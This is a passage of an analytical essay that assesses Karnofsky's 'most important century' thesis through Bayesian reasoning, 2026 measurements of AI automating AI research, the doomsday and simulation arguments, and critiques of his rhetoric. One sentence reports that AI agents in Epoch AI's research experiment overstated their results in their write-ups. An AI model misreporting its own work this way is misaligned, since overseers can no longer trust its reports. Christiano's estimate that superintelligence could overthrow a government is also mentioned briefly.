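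Karnofsky also argues, about transformative AI in particular, that we should be quite open to disruptive and even revolutionary changes over several decades, so careful estimates can be credible although they involve a lot of guesswork. Becker-Kahn replies that if we know little about when a technology will arrive, it might come in 2040 or in 2400, and anyone who says "by 2100" needs reasons to rule out the later dates. He is right that openness alone can't justify Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance by 2100, but it does count against a skeptic who puts the chance at 1%, because that figure also requires knowledge that nobody has.

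### The evidence of 2026

Evidence about AI must show both that transformative AI is likely this century and that its arrival would settle the long-term future. Garfinkel's prior of 0.2% covers both together. If the prior chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution is 10% within a lifetime, and only such a change could be decisive, then the 0.2% prior implies a 2% chance that such a change would be decisive. Proof that transformative AI was coming would therefore raise the probability of a decisive century only to 2%, a Bayes factor of about 10. The rest of the factor of 100 has to come from reasons to think that AI would be more decisive than farming or steam power were. Karnofsky's 2021 figures imply at least a 25% chance that transformative AI would be decisive if it arrived.

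Recent measurements bear almost entirely on whether transformative AI is coming. In September 2026 the company where Karnofsky now works published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an estimate of how much AI research AI already does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
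2. Its model Claude studied how people and AI carried out the work.
3. A separate Claude grader then rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which the research group Epoch AI had designed.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did at least as much as a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

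A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is what we would expect on the way to AI that can do research by itself. But the company used its own models to rate its own work, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. The tasks that people still do may also be the ones that matter most for new discoveries.

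Epoch AI tested one of those. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

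*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because an agent can carry out most steps of a quarter of a company's tasks and still be poor at coming up with new ideas, which accounts for few of the tasks. Epoch AI's experiment used only one human invention as its standard, so it can't show how far the models fall short across research. It also tested them at only one point in time, and the share of work that Claude leads had been close to zero half a year earlier.

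Outside evaluators have struggled to establish how much faster research has become. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic with unusual access, and the news agency AP (2026) summarized the result as AI development moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. Two weeks later METR published a broader evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

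Suppose there was a 30% chance of seeing AI lead this much research by 2026 if transformative AI arrives this century, and a 3% chance if it doesn't. These guesses give a rough Bayes factor of 10. Models could easily fail Epoch AI's test in 2026 and still succeed in 2040, so suppose the agents would fail it 80% of the time if transformative AI is coming this century and 95% of the time if it isn't. Their failure then lowers the factor only to about 8. A factor of that size would raise a 10% prior chance of transformative AI this century to about 48%.

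The chance that this century is decisive also depends on how likely transformative AI is to be decisive. If that likelihood is 2%, the chance of a decisive century is about 1%. If it is 25%, the chance is about 12%. Choosing between these figures depends on arguments about whether AI could take control from people or fix values permanently, and no measurement of Claude's work bears on that. People who follow the research closely may give much higher numbers for both probabilities. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In 2021 he was discussing which hypotheses strangeness should make us doubt. His current estimate comes from a concrete scenario about AI companies and doesn't rely on the age of the galaxy.

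Karnofsky's emphasis seems to have moved in the same direction. He still talks about living in a special era, but now uses the argument about growth. Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) is a podcast episode recorded after he joined Anthropic. Its show notes list questions about whether progress has peaked, how long economic growth can last and whether swarms of AI systems could speed up science, but none about settling the galaxy. His later interview with Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, is mostly about practical work, and he lists 39 projects he would like people to take on.

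## Other explanations of why we seem to live so early

Garfinkel's estimate, like Karnofsky's essay, starts from the belief that we may be living near the beginning of a vast future. Karnofsky agrees that this would be an improbable place to find ourselves, and told William Kiely in the forum thread that, on such reasoning, it seems much likelier that we would belong to a later and more populous civilization. He accepts the improbability because what we know about technology and the empty galaxy suggests that we are early. Someone who finds it just as improbable could instead conclude that the vast future will never come, or that the world only looks early. They could also reply that history has no end, in which case everybody lives near the start.

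### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter, who also proposed the hard steps, and the philosopher John Leslie used our earliness as evidence that humanity will not last long. Their argument needs only the self-sampling assumption and the number of people born so far, which is about 115 billion. If you are a random member of the human race, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5% to be born. In that case

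total births < 115 billion ÷ 0.05 = 2.3 trillion

At 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in about 17,000 years.

Anyone among the first 5.75 billion people who had reasoned this way would have expected fewer than 115 billion births in total, and there have already been more. This doesn't refute the argument, since a method that works for 95% of people must fail for the other 5%. But Karnofsky thinks we are among the earliest people, for whom the method fails.

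If the argument works, it seriously undermines Karnofsky's view. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a settled galaxy with a trillion trillion people, and 60% to a history that ends after 200 billion births. The probability that a random person has our exact place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion in the short history and 1 in a trillion trillion in the long one. The Bayes factor against the settled galaxy is therefore 5 trillion, which lowers its probability from 40% to about 1 in 7.5 trillion. Our place in the birth order would then be enough to justify near-certainty that the galaxy won't be settled, which Karnofsky thought no skeptic could justify.

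Gott's version of the argument, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which Sagan found "vaporish", uses time instead of births. If we live in the middle 95% of our species' history, our species will last for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it has already existed. For a species about 200,000 years old, the upper bound is about 8 million more years. Gott also concluded that we are unlikely to colonize the galaxy. But at today's birth rate, 8 million years would contain about 10^15 births, hundreds of times more than the version based on births allows, so the forecast depends heavily on whether we count years or births.

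In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott's method ignores what else we know. He grants the proposal "a grain of truth" but denies that it has the universal predictive power Gott claimed. For example, the method gives a 50-year-old stranger a 2.5% chance of living another 1,950 years, which we reject because we know how long people live. The objection resembles Sagan's reply to Gott, but it is weaker for technological species because we know much less about how long they last.

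### How the self-indication assumption cancels it

A popular answer among philosophers who reject the doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption, which makes worlds more probable in proportion to their population. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, illustrates it with an example that has only two possible futures, a short one with 100 billion people in all and a long one with 100 trillion. He supposes that the ordinary evidence about risk favors the long one by 19 to 1.

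| Step | Odds of the long future | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence about risk | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Doomsday argument alone: divide by 1,000 | 0.019 to 1 | 1.9% |
| Self-indication as well: multiply by 1,000 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

The long future has 1,000 times as many people, so a random person in it is 1,000 times less likely to have our birth rank. But it also has 1,000 times as many chances to exist, so the two factors cancel, as they would for any other ratio of population sizes.

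Bostrom illustrated an awkward consequence of the self-indication assumption with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, one implying a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other a trillion times more. A cheap experiment would decide between them, but the philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because the assumption already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely. Mogensen offers a partial defense. The philosopher knows that she occupies one particular place, and under either theory exactly one person does. A random observer would be a trillion times less likely to occupy that place in the larger universe, so this knowledge cancels that theory's advantage.

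Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, answers the argument differently, using a version of the principle that we should usually match our confidence to the known chances. Suppose a fair coin, to be tossed next century, will decide between Mogensen's two futures. According to the doomsday argument, we can already be 99.9% sure that the toss will result in the short one. It is much easier to believe that the argument is mistaken than that we can predict a fair coin toss from our birth rank.

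The dispute over the doomsday argument isn't settled, but anyone unsure whether it is sound should lower their estimate by less than the argument implies. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of being sound should cut a 40% chance of a settled galaxy to about 36%, while accepting the argument outright would cut it to 1 in 7.5 trillion.

Gott thought the argument called for urgent action. He wrote in New Scientist that extinction is a very real possibility and that we should start colonizing space very soon. His calculation can't support that advice by itself, because it gives the same answer whether or not anyone tries to colonize space. It does lower the estimated stakes, because on the doomsday argument, the more people a long future would hold, the less likely it is, in about the same proportion. With Mogensen's starting odds, the expected number of people in the long future is about 1.9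 trillion whether that future would hold 100 trillion people or a trillion trillion. That is still more than 200 times the number alive today, so preventing extinction would remain extremely valuable, though much less so than estimates based on trillions of trillions of future people imply.

### Why MacAskill's argument survives

MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption but says that his own argument survives it. The assumption changes how likely we should think each population size is, but not the fraction of a given population that can be among its most influential million members. In a population of a trillion trillion, that fraction is one in a million trillion. Since the assumption favors larger populations, it makes our being so influential harder to believe.

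Mogensen goes further and makes a second doomsday argument, based on importance. He ranks people by the expected impact of the best action available to them, whether or not they take it. Suppose that 10 billion people live through the time of perils and that they are the most important people there will ever be. They make up 10% of a population of 100 billion but only 0.01% of a population of 100 trillion. Finding ourselves among them therefore favors the short future by a factor of 1,000, as our birth rank did.

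Mogensen claims that the self-indication assumption doesn't block the argument this time. If we know where we are, we already know that we were born before anyone who will exist only in the long future, so learning our birth rank adds nothing. But we can't infer from where we are that we are important, so our importance is separate evidence. The extra probability that the assumption gives to a long future only cancels the evidence of our location, which leaves the evidence of our importance in place.

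This step depends on how we expected important people to be spread over history. If they were equally likely to live at any point in history, an early person had a 10% chance of being important in the short future and a 0.01% chance in the long one, and Mogensen's factor of 1,000 is right. If they were certain to be among the first 100 billion people, an early person's chance is 10% in both futures, and our importance is not evidence for either one. Shlegeris and Ord both gave reasons to expect influence to come early, such as the vulnerability of a species that lives on one planet. The better those reasons are, the weaker the second doomsday argument is.

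Mogensen leans toward another explanation, that we are much less influential than we seem. Perhaps complex networks and sluggish institutions cancel out our efforts to reduce extinction risk, leaving us as unable to prevent our extinction as the triceratops were. Our era could then be the most dangerous in history without making us important. He isn't sure whether preventing extinction would still be a high priority in that case. MacAskill's chapter is more definite, concluding that people who care about the long run should generally invest their resources for a time when they can do more good.

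### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument, which he published in 2003, offers another way to explain why we seem to be early. He argued that at least one of these statements is true:

- Almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they can run large numbers of detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
- Almost no civilization that gains this ability uses it to any great extent.
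- We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Suppose that 1 civilization in 100 gains the ability to simulate histories, and that each of these runs 10,000 simulations with as many people as its real history. There are then 10,000 simulated histories for every 100 real ones, and about 99% of the people who think they live in an early civilization are wrong. The argument assumes that simulated people would be conscious and have experiences like ours. In a summary of Teruji Thomas's work, Riley Harris notes that the argument can only be as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber real ones. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20%.

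Karnofsky lists "a dream. Or a simulation" among the reasons why nobody may settle the galaxy, but it bears on his argument more closely than the others. The future he describes, with billions of years of starlight powering computers full of digital people, could produce enormous numbers of simulations. If a trillion trillion people will live and only one in a million of them is in a simulation of an early time, the simulated people outnumber the 115 billion real early people by almost 9 million to one. In a larger future, an even smaller share of people would need to be in such simulations to make our apparent position misleading.

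Shlegeris says that anyone who applies MacAskill's odds strictly should conclude that the future is short or that we are badly mistaken about our place in it. As ways we could be mistaken, he mentions the possibilities that we are living in a simulation, dreaming or insane.

In a related comment under Karnofsky's essay, Christiano said he thought most participants in the thread already accepted that most observers like us are mistaken about whether they will be able to colonize the stars. He said the point that every future is wild is more compelling once such arguments are set aside. His suggestion that a skeptic should doubt the stars themselves sounds absurd to most people, but it is a serious possibility to someone who takes simulations seriously, since simulated people would see the same sky and might never reach any of it.

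#### How much it lowers the stakes

Brian Tomasik, a researcher concerned with reducing suffering, estimated what this means for someone choosing between helping now and influencing the distant future. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), his example of the first is turning lawns into gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His example of the second is spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate whole ecosystems in detail. He suggests that you think of yourself as all your copies at once, real and simulated, because they all make the same choice. Most simulations are probably short, so work on the distant future pays off only for the real copies. Help for those nearby pays off for every copy. The ratio between the good done in the two ways is roughly

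far future ÷ near term = T × D ÷ (E/N + F)

E/N is the ratio of the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two to the amount in the far future. Tomasik puts it at 10^-30 or less.

| Quantity | Guess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T, the value of influencing a unit of future experience compared with a present one | 10,000 | A small share of future experience may be extremely intense |
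| D, the discount for how hard the far future is to influence | 1 in 1,000 | We may misjudge the effects, and later generations may undo them |
| F, the share of future experience in simulations of planets about to expand into space | 1 in a million | Perhaps 1 in 10,000 goes to simulated ancestors, and 1% of that to times like ours |

Without simulations, F is zero and the far future matters 10^31 times more than the near term. With Tomasik's guess, it matters 10^7 times more. The ratio falls even if we are not confident that we are simulated. If there is only a 1% chance that F is as high as one in a million, the ratio is about 10^9, because nearly all the expected good from near-term help comes from the cases with many copies.

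F is the least certain number in the calculation. Tomasik says that the share might be close to 100% or below 10^-15, and the second figure would put the ratio back up to at least 10^16. But with his values for T and D, even an F of 100% would leave the far future ahead by ten to one. Near-term help comes out ahead only if the other guesses change too. For example, if T is 1, F must be above 1 in 1,000. The simulation argument therefore removes most of the advantage of working on the distant future, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop.

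#### The president who suspects a delusion

Ofer, a commenter in the thread, thought that the probability of being mistaken mattered less than what people in our position ought to do. In ofer's example, Alice finds herself elected president of the United States. She reasons that far more people are deluded about being president than are president, so she is probably deluded. The citizens would still want everyone in her situation to govern rather than spend their time trying to overcome a possible delusion. Little is lost if the deluded ones act as though they were president, but the country badly needs the real one to act. Tomasik quotes a similar reply from Michael Vassar, who said that a person who thinks he is Napoleon should still act like Napoleon, because if he is right his actions matter a great deal.

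Alice can follow this advice without believing that she is president. Similarly, a person can work to prevent an AI catastrophe while thinking this century probably isn't decisive. The advice does not make Karnofsky's claim any more probable, so it does not weaken a fishiness argument about what to believe.

This reasoning also works only while the mistake does little harm in total. If a thousand deluded Alices each do a little harm by neglecting their families, the country should still want Alice to govern. If there are a trillion of them, the harm to their families starts to affect the decision. Tomasik's calculation makes that comparison, since every simulated copy who works for a future that will never come gives up the chance to help the people and animals nearby. On his numbers, Alice should still govern, by a margin of 10 million to one.

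### An endless future

Maxwell Tabarrok denies that our earliness needs an explanation. His EA Forum post *The Most Important Century is not Unlikely* draws on the physicist David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which uses a thought experiment by the mathematician David Hilbert about a hotel with infinitely many rooms. Guests get rid of their trash by passing it to higher-numbered rooms, so they prefer low numbers, where there are fewer bags to pass on. Someone in room 1,000 might feel lucky, but so should someone in room 10^36, since infinitely many rooms lie beyond both. No room number is typical. If history goes on forever, no century is typical either, and everyone who ever lives will find themselves surprisingly close to the start.

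The mathematics supports the claim that there is no typical room. Picking a room at random would require giving every room the same probability, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, never 1. So the self-sampling assumption gives no answer in an endless future, and there is no equivalent of MacAskill's one in a million trillion. This means that nobody can calculate how likely our earliness is. It doesn't show that our earliness is likely, which is what the post's title suggests. A defender of the doomsday argument could also treat an endless future as the limit of longer and longer finite ones, each of which makes our position less probable than the last.

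It is also doubtful whether an endless future is available. Tabarrok says that current cosmology allows an unbounded number of computations in a universe that is infinite in space and time. But our descendants couldn't use all of that universe, because its accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. MacAskill puts the number of galaxies we could still reach at about 8 billion.

The main difficulty, which Tabarrok raises himself, is that progress can continue forever and still be bounded, like a curve that rises steeply and then levels off toward a ceiling it never reaches. If growth of 2% a year ran into the limit set by the galaxy's atoms after about 8,100 years, there would be almost no growth in the endless centuries afterwards. Everyone would still be early, but only people in roughly the first 81 centuries would live during rapid growth, so our position would be special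 even if the future were infinite.

Tabarrok considers several explanations. Growth might continue but slow down, as in Patel's simmer, which leaves our fast growth unexplained. Growth might accelerate until it becomes infinite within a finite time. Ever-faster minds would then have endless experiences before that moment, so everyone would again be near the beginning, but he admits that this century would still be the most important. Or growth might stay exponential forever, and every later century would be as distinctive as ours. Only this last explanation would make our century unexceptional, as he wants, and it requires progress without any physical limit.

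Deutsch believes in unlimited progress and sees no reason to single out AI. He argues that human minds can already understand anything that can be understood, so AI could make thinking faster but never produce a mind superior in kind. He thinks innovation wouldn't overwhelm us, because nobody would feel hurried if everyone could think a million times as fast. Tabarrok notes that Deutsch and Karnofsky nevertheless both expect technology to have huge effects over the next century and think it important to promote and prepare for that change.

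If growth has no limit, later generations may be able to correct nearly all of our mistakes, so the choice of who governs the first settlements would matter much less. But they could not correct extinction. Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk of extinction per century shrinks toward zero fast enough for the sum of all the risks to be finite. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and halves every century after that, humanity has about a 70% chance of surviving forever, and more than half of the total risk falls in this century.

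## Checking for a false dilemma and for persuasion in place of argument

Karnofsky's title refers to "all possible views", so it makes sense to check his argument for a false dilemma, which presents an incomplete list of options as complete. "Either you took the money or you know who did" is a false dilemma if you might have been asleep when it was taken. The reasoning from such a list can be flawless, so the list itself has to be checked. Karnofsky's list of futures leaves out Tabarrok's endless history, and his essay has only one line on the simulation argument. His critics have mostly raised other objections.

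### Whether the essay leaves out a view

The essay's list of possible futures is nearly complete. People or machines from Earth will settle the galaxy soon, settle it later, or never settle it, and Karnofsky ends his reasons for "never" with a catch-all, "Maybe something else I'm not thinking of." The list has no obvious place for the view that our descendants will settle a thousand nearby stars and then stop, but this omission doesn't weaken his argument, because on that view we would still be living remarkably early. If each of those stars supported 10 billion people, 10 trillion people would be alive at once, more than a thousand times as many as now.

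Karnofsky says he is calling "every possible belief on this topic" wild, but he describes only two beliefs, which don't cover everything people can believe. One is that we are "basically assured" of never spreading through the galaxy, and the other is that we have a "decent chance" of doing so.

Karnofsky already spreads his belief over many futures, so that option is not one of the gaps. He gives more than half of his probability to the ways settlement could fail and the rest to success. Michael St Jules, whose best guess was near 50%, told Karnofsky he would consider only figures between about 10% and 90% when working out whether a project was worth funding, and that whole range counts as a decent chance.

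The argument leaves out the option of suspending judgment. Someone may think that nobody can put a probability on events 100,000 years away, and refuse to try. This person isn't assured of anything and doesn't claim that we have a decent chance either, and declining to answer isn't wild. The claim that every possible view is wild is therefore false. But this does little to help a listener who wants to dismiss the forecast about AI, because calling the odds of living at a decisive time infinitesimal already means putting a probability on the distant future.

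Low probabilities of settlement leave a more serious gap. Suppose someone gives settlement a 3% chance and thinks there is a 50% chance that its course will be fixed within 10,000 years. Garfinkel's two steps give a prior of about 1 in 6,700 that this century is decisive, and evidence about AI with a Bayes factor of 100 raises it to only 1.5%. Someone who starts from 40% instead ends up at 17%. The person who starts from 3% isn't overconfident and doesn't disagree with the essay, but is still far from Karnofsky's conclusion.

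On Reflective Altruism, Thorstad describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone answers criticism of a strong view about the future by asking critics to grant it only a nontrivial probability. He mainly targets a claim about extinction risk, but the argument in the 2021 essay similarly requires only a nontrivial probability, which the person who assigns 3% has already granted.

Karnofsky also says that many of the reasons for "never" seem wild in their own way. Even if all of them did, "never" itself might not be wild. It is surprising when a particular person wins a lottery, but not when somebody does. Similarly, it would be very surprising if aliens were hiding among the stars, but it might be quite ordinary for some obstacle or other to stop us. His list of reasons begins with obstacles such as engineering problems and lack of interest.

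The title's symmetry also depends on using "wild" in two senses, for an unusual time in history and for a person's overconfidence. Karnofsky's argument would be just as strong if he dropped the symmetry and simply said that skeptics who are nearly certain are overconfident.

### Crazyism

The day after the essay appeared, a commenter posting as MakoYass quoted a definition of "crazyism", a position about consciousness that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2014) calls a view bizarre if most people without special training confidently believe it is false. He calls it crazy if it is bizarre and the evidence doesn't compel us to accept it. Relativity is bizarre but not crazy, because the evidence does compel us to accept it. A crazyist about a topic holds that at least one of its central truths is crazy.

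Schwitzgebel considers four kinds of theory about the mind and argues that each has bizarre consequences once someone works out the details:

- **Materialism**, on which everything is made of matter. If pain is a particular state of brain cells, an alien without brain cells could never feel it, however much it screamed. If pain is whatever links injuries to reactions in the right way, a huge contraption of beer cans and windmills could feel it.
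- **Dualism**, on which people also have immaterial souls. Its defenders have to say which animals have souls, and Descartes concluded that a cat has no more experience than a clever machine.
- **Idealism**, on which there is no material world at all.
- **Compromises**, such as David Chalmers's suggestion that even a thermostat may have something like experience.

One of the four views must be right, so something bizarre is true. But experts disagree about which, and nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness. Schwitzgebel therefore doubts that any of them deserves a probability much above 50%.

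If every option is equally strange, strangeness can't help anyone choose between them. Suppose that, before considering strangeness, someone gives a 10% chance to expansion starting this century, 30% to a later start and 60% to no expansion. If they then divide each figure by ten because all three options are strange, and rescale the results to total 100%, they get the original figures back. They can no longer dismiss the 10% option for being strange, but they have no reason to raise it above 10% either.

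Schwitzgebel keeps to this limit. He argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, but he treats its consciousness only as an open possibility. He also denies recommending "epistemic anarchy". The theory that people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes, starting on their eighteenth birthday, still deserves a probability very close to zero, because nothing supports it and the bizarreness of its rivals doesn't make it more likely.

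Schwitzgebel, in *The Weirdness of the World*, extends the argument to the structure of the cosmos and advises readers to "distribute your credence across a wide range of bizarre options". He also distinguishes philosophy that closes, by reducing the possibilities to one, from philosophy that opens, by adding possibilities that people had overlooked or dismissed too quickly. The 2021 essay is philosophy that opens. Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 is the closing kind, and he needs evidence about AI to support it.

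The comparison with consciousness fails if the options are not equally strange. If the person in the example divides the probability of expansion this century by 100, divides that of later expansion by 10 and leaves "never" unchanged, the results are about 0.2%, 5% and 95%. Crazyism about the galaxy's future would also need every option to be bizarre, but "never" isn't bizarre by Schwitzgebel's definition, since few people are confident that humans will fill the galaxy. Karnofsky conceded that early extinction would not be particularly wild.

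*Futurism Is Always Extreme* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, makes a claim close to Karnofsky's title. It defines rigorous thinking about the future as building a model of the world, with a rule for getting from one state to the next, and then "turning the crank". It says such thinking "cannot, by construction, produce normal or mundane futures". If that's true, it is a reason to trust the results less. A method that gives an extreme answer whatever the world is like provides a Bayes factor of 1, so its answer is no evidence about whether the future will be extreme.

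### An undefined superlative

Becker-Kahn, who objected that Karnofsky hadn't connected his list of unusual facts with AI, also thinks Karnofsky never says anywhere in the series what would make one century more important than another. Karnofsky could have defined a quantity called importance and estimated it for different centuries, or stated a test that a century must pass. Without either, Becker-Kahn says, a critic can't explain precisely why the arguments fail. MacAskill had to supply his own definition before he could examine Parfit's claim.

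Karnofsky did publish an explanation of "most important century", which gives the phrase two meanings. The first is that this century is the most important for humanity because it is when humans as we know them stop being the main force in the world. Becker-Kahn objects that this gives a reason for the claim instead of defining the phrase, as if someone said that 4 is the most important number because it equals 2 + 2. He also points out that "we could be in the most important century" gives no probability for "could". The estimate of 15–30% comes much later, qualified by "in one sense or another".

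He thinks this vagueness makes the series more persuasive. Many people will agree that "this could be the most important century" even though they would reject most of the precise claims it might stand for. A sympathetic reader can also change the phrase's meaning to suit each new argument without noticing.

Readers took the phrase in very different ways. In 2022 a critic on the EA Forum read it as a prophecy that no later century could be wilder or more significant, and called it pessimistic. A commenter replied that people should stop using the words "most important" and restated the claim as the Time of Perils view, which holds that in roughly this century humanity will face a high risk of extinction and also develop the technology to remove almost all the known risks.

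Becker-Kahn's sharpest accusation is that Karnofsky's claim changes when someone challenges it. Karnofsky writes that even if he is wrong about the "most important century", he would still consider the general idea "importantly right", and that he mainly wants to convey how alarming it would be to develop such powerful AI. Becker-Kahn replies that Karnofsky still uses the phrase in earnest, but can always tell critics that he didn't mean it literally.

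Karnofsky had answered part of this in the comments under *Forecasting transformative AI*. A reader complained that Karnofsky tended to confuse the claim that transformative AI is coming this century with the claim that this century is the most important one. The reader preferred the simple message that "AI will be really, really big". Karnofsky replied that he gave the two claims separate probabilities, and that the second was substantially less likely. He had considered saying "extraordinarily important century", but thought it would sound too weak to most readers. The reader apologized for missing some passages that separate the claims, but still doubted that anyone would fix humanity's values this century.

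Karnofsky didn't hide the difference between his headline and the forecast beneath it, but he kept the headline even though he considered it less likely to be true. This fault affects the conclusion because strangeness is a much stronger reason to doubt a "most important century" than to doubt transformative AI. A reader who goes from accepting the AI forecast to believing the headline has skipped most of the argument.

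A viewer of *the most important century the animation*, an animated version of the series, asked whether our choices would change if this were only the 17th most important century. The reader who wanted the simpler message similarly said that if several more revolutions as large as the one from AI were to come, the probability that this century is the most important might fall by a factor of ten, but what we should do now would hardly change. That seems right for someone deciding whether to work on AI safety. It's less clear for MacAskill's donor, who has to choose between spending now and saving for a better opportunity, since sixteen more important centuries in the future would be a good reason to save.

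### Calling two views "the same"

Becker-Kahn was also baffled by Karnofsky's statement that his view and the conservative view are the same "in the scheme of things". He had thought the scheme of things was the claim that this particular century matters most. If the technology for settling the galaxy is a necessary part of that claim, it must matter which of the next 1,000 centuries it appears in. If it isn't necessary, he asks why Karnofsky spends so much time on the technology.

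A commenter replied with a reconstruction of the passage:

1. People reject Karnofsky's view because it would mean that we live at a very unusual time.
2. If expansion starts 100,000 years from now, we still live at nearly as unusual a time, because the wait is so short compared with what comes after.
3. The objection seems to be a bad one against the conservative view.
4. So perhaps we shouldn't trust it against Karnofsky's view either.

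The commenter added that Karnofsky does say the conservative view is less urgent for people alive today, and admitted that a philosophy journal would have made him spell all this out.

This is almost certainly what Karnofsky meant, and it answers Becker-Kahn's question. The passage only has to weaken an objection, not show that the date is unimportant. But step 4 works only against an objection to living at an unusual time. A skeptic who asks why the decisive century should be this one, out of the next thousand, is raising a different objection, which doesn't apply to the conservative view. The passage doesn't reduce that skeptic's factor of 1,000.

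### Language that lowers the reader's guard

Becker-Kahn also complains about how the series sounds. Rewriting it in flat academic prose would remove these complaints without making the premises any stronger or weaker.

Karnofsky often calls his thesis strange, "wacky" or like science fiction. Becker-Kahn compares this with the opening "What I'm about to say might sound crazy, but…", which raises the listener's doubt before the listener can and so makes it feel already answered. He also thinks the strangeness attracts people. He suspects that young idealists who come to effective altruism in search of meaning adopt the view partly for the thrill of living at the most important time. He says a writer who cares more about truth than persuasion has something of a duty to leave such language out.

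That rule is too strict for the 2021 essay, which is about strangeness and can hardly avoid mentioning it. Karnofsky also bluntly states the case against himself there, including the suggestion that he has delusions of grandeur. The criticism fits the later essays better, where the evidence about AI ought to persuade readers without help from the tone. Becker-Kahn's suspicion about motives is a version of the fishiness argument, and it applies to readers as much as to Karnofsky.

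He also warns about detail. Karnofsky describes AI that automates science, an economic explosion, digital people and a civilization that spreads across the galaxy. Each addition makes the story more vivid but less probable, because more things have to be true together. Psychologists call the failure to notice this the conjunction fallacy. Karnofsky avoids it in his own figures, which fall from about two-thirds for transformative AI by 2100 to as little as one-sixth once he includes the galactic civilization. But a reader who remembers the scenes and forgets the figures may feel that the case grew stronger with each addition.

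#### The dispute over rigor

Becker-Kahn opens his essay by saying that Karnofsky claims to examine strange possibilities "with as much rigour as possible", and calls the claim almost ridiculous. A commenter objected that the quotation was misleading. In the original, Karnofsky says that his work at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy taught him to be open to strange possibilities while examining them as rigorously as he can. He doesn't say that the blog posts meet that standard. Another reader had already taken Becker-Kahn's version to mean that the posts did, and corrected his own comments after seeing the exchange.

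The commenter was right about the quotation. But Becker-Kahn answered that readers will naturally assume Karnofsky examined the thesis rigorously, because he says in the next sentence that he has invested a lot in examining it. This answer has some merit, since readers can't check an examination that Karnofsky doesn't show them.

Other defenders said that Karnofsky was writing accessible blog posts, not philosophy papers, and one wanted Becker-Kahn to construct the best version of the argument before attacking it. A critic replied that the burden was on Karnofsky to set out the argument clearly, because he was asking readers to go from a prior of 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 5, which takes a Bayes factor of 2.5 million. Another commenter noted that Karnofsky's blog presents the series as the core of his writing on AI, and thought it should therefore meet a fairly high standard.

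Karnofsky thinks that other facts about our era already supply a large part of that factor, but he never sets out this step as a calculation. Garfinkel did so in a comment three days after the essay appeared, and Karnofsky agreed with him about two weeks later. The essay therefore had a respectable argument behind it, but its informality would have made that argument hard to find for someone who read only the essay.

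### Why long arguments seem to defeat their critics

Becker-Kahn borrows another point from Philip Trammell's blog post *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*. Trammell imagines a claim that rests on a long chain of loose inferences, each of which seems plausible by itself. Most people who try to follow the chain give up, but at different steps.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, and 10% of the remaining readers find a flaw and leave at each one. Only about 35% reach the end, and the rest reject the conclusion. Yet everyone who finishes believes it, and they can sincerely say that each critic either hasn't read to the end or has made a mistake that 90% of the readers at that step avoided.

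Trammell concludes that the disagreement of everyone who leaves the argument along the way is evidence against it, even if each person's reason looks weak. The strength of that evidence depends on why they leave. Suppose 10% of the remaining readers leave at each step of a ten-step argument. If they leave because each step really has a 10% chance of being false, and the steps are independent, the conclusion has a 35% chance of being true. But the same number would leave if every step were true and a tenth of the remaining readers misunderstood each one. Trammell's point is therefore a good reason for believers to be less confident, but it doesn't identify an error. It also applies more to the whole series, which links many claims about AI, economics and space, than to the 2021 essay, which reaches a modest conclusion in a few steps.

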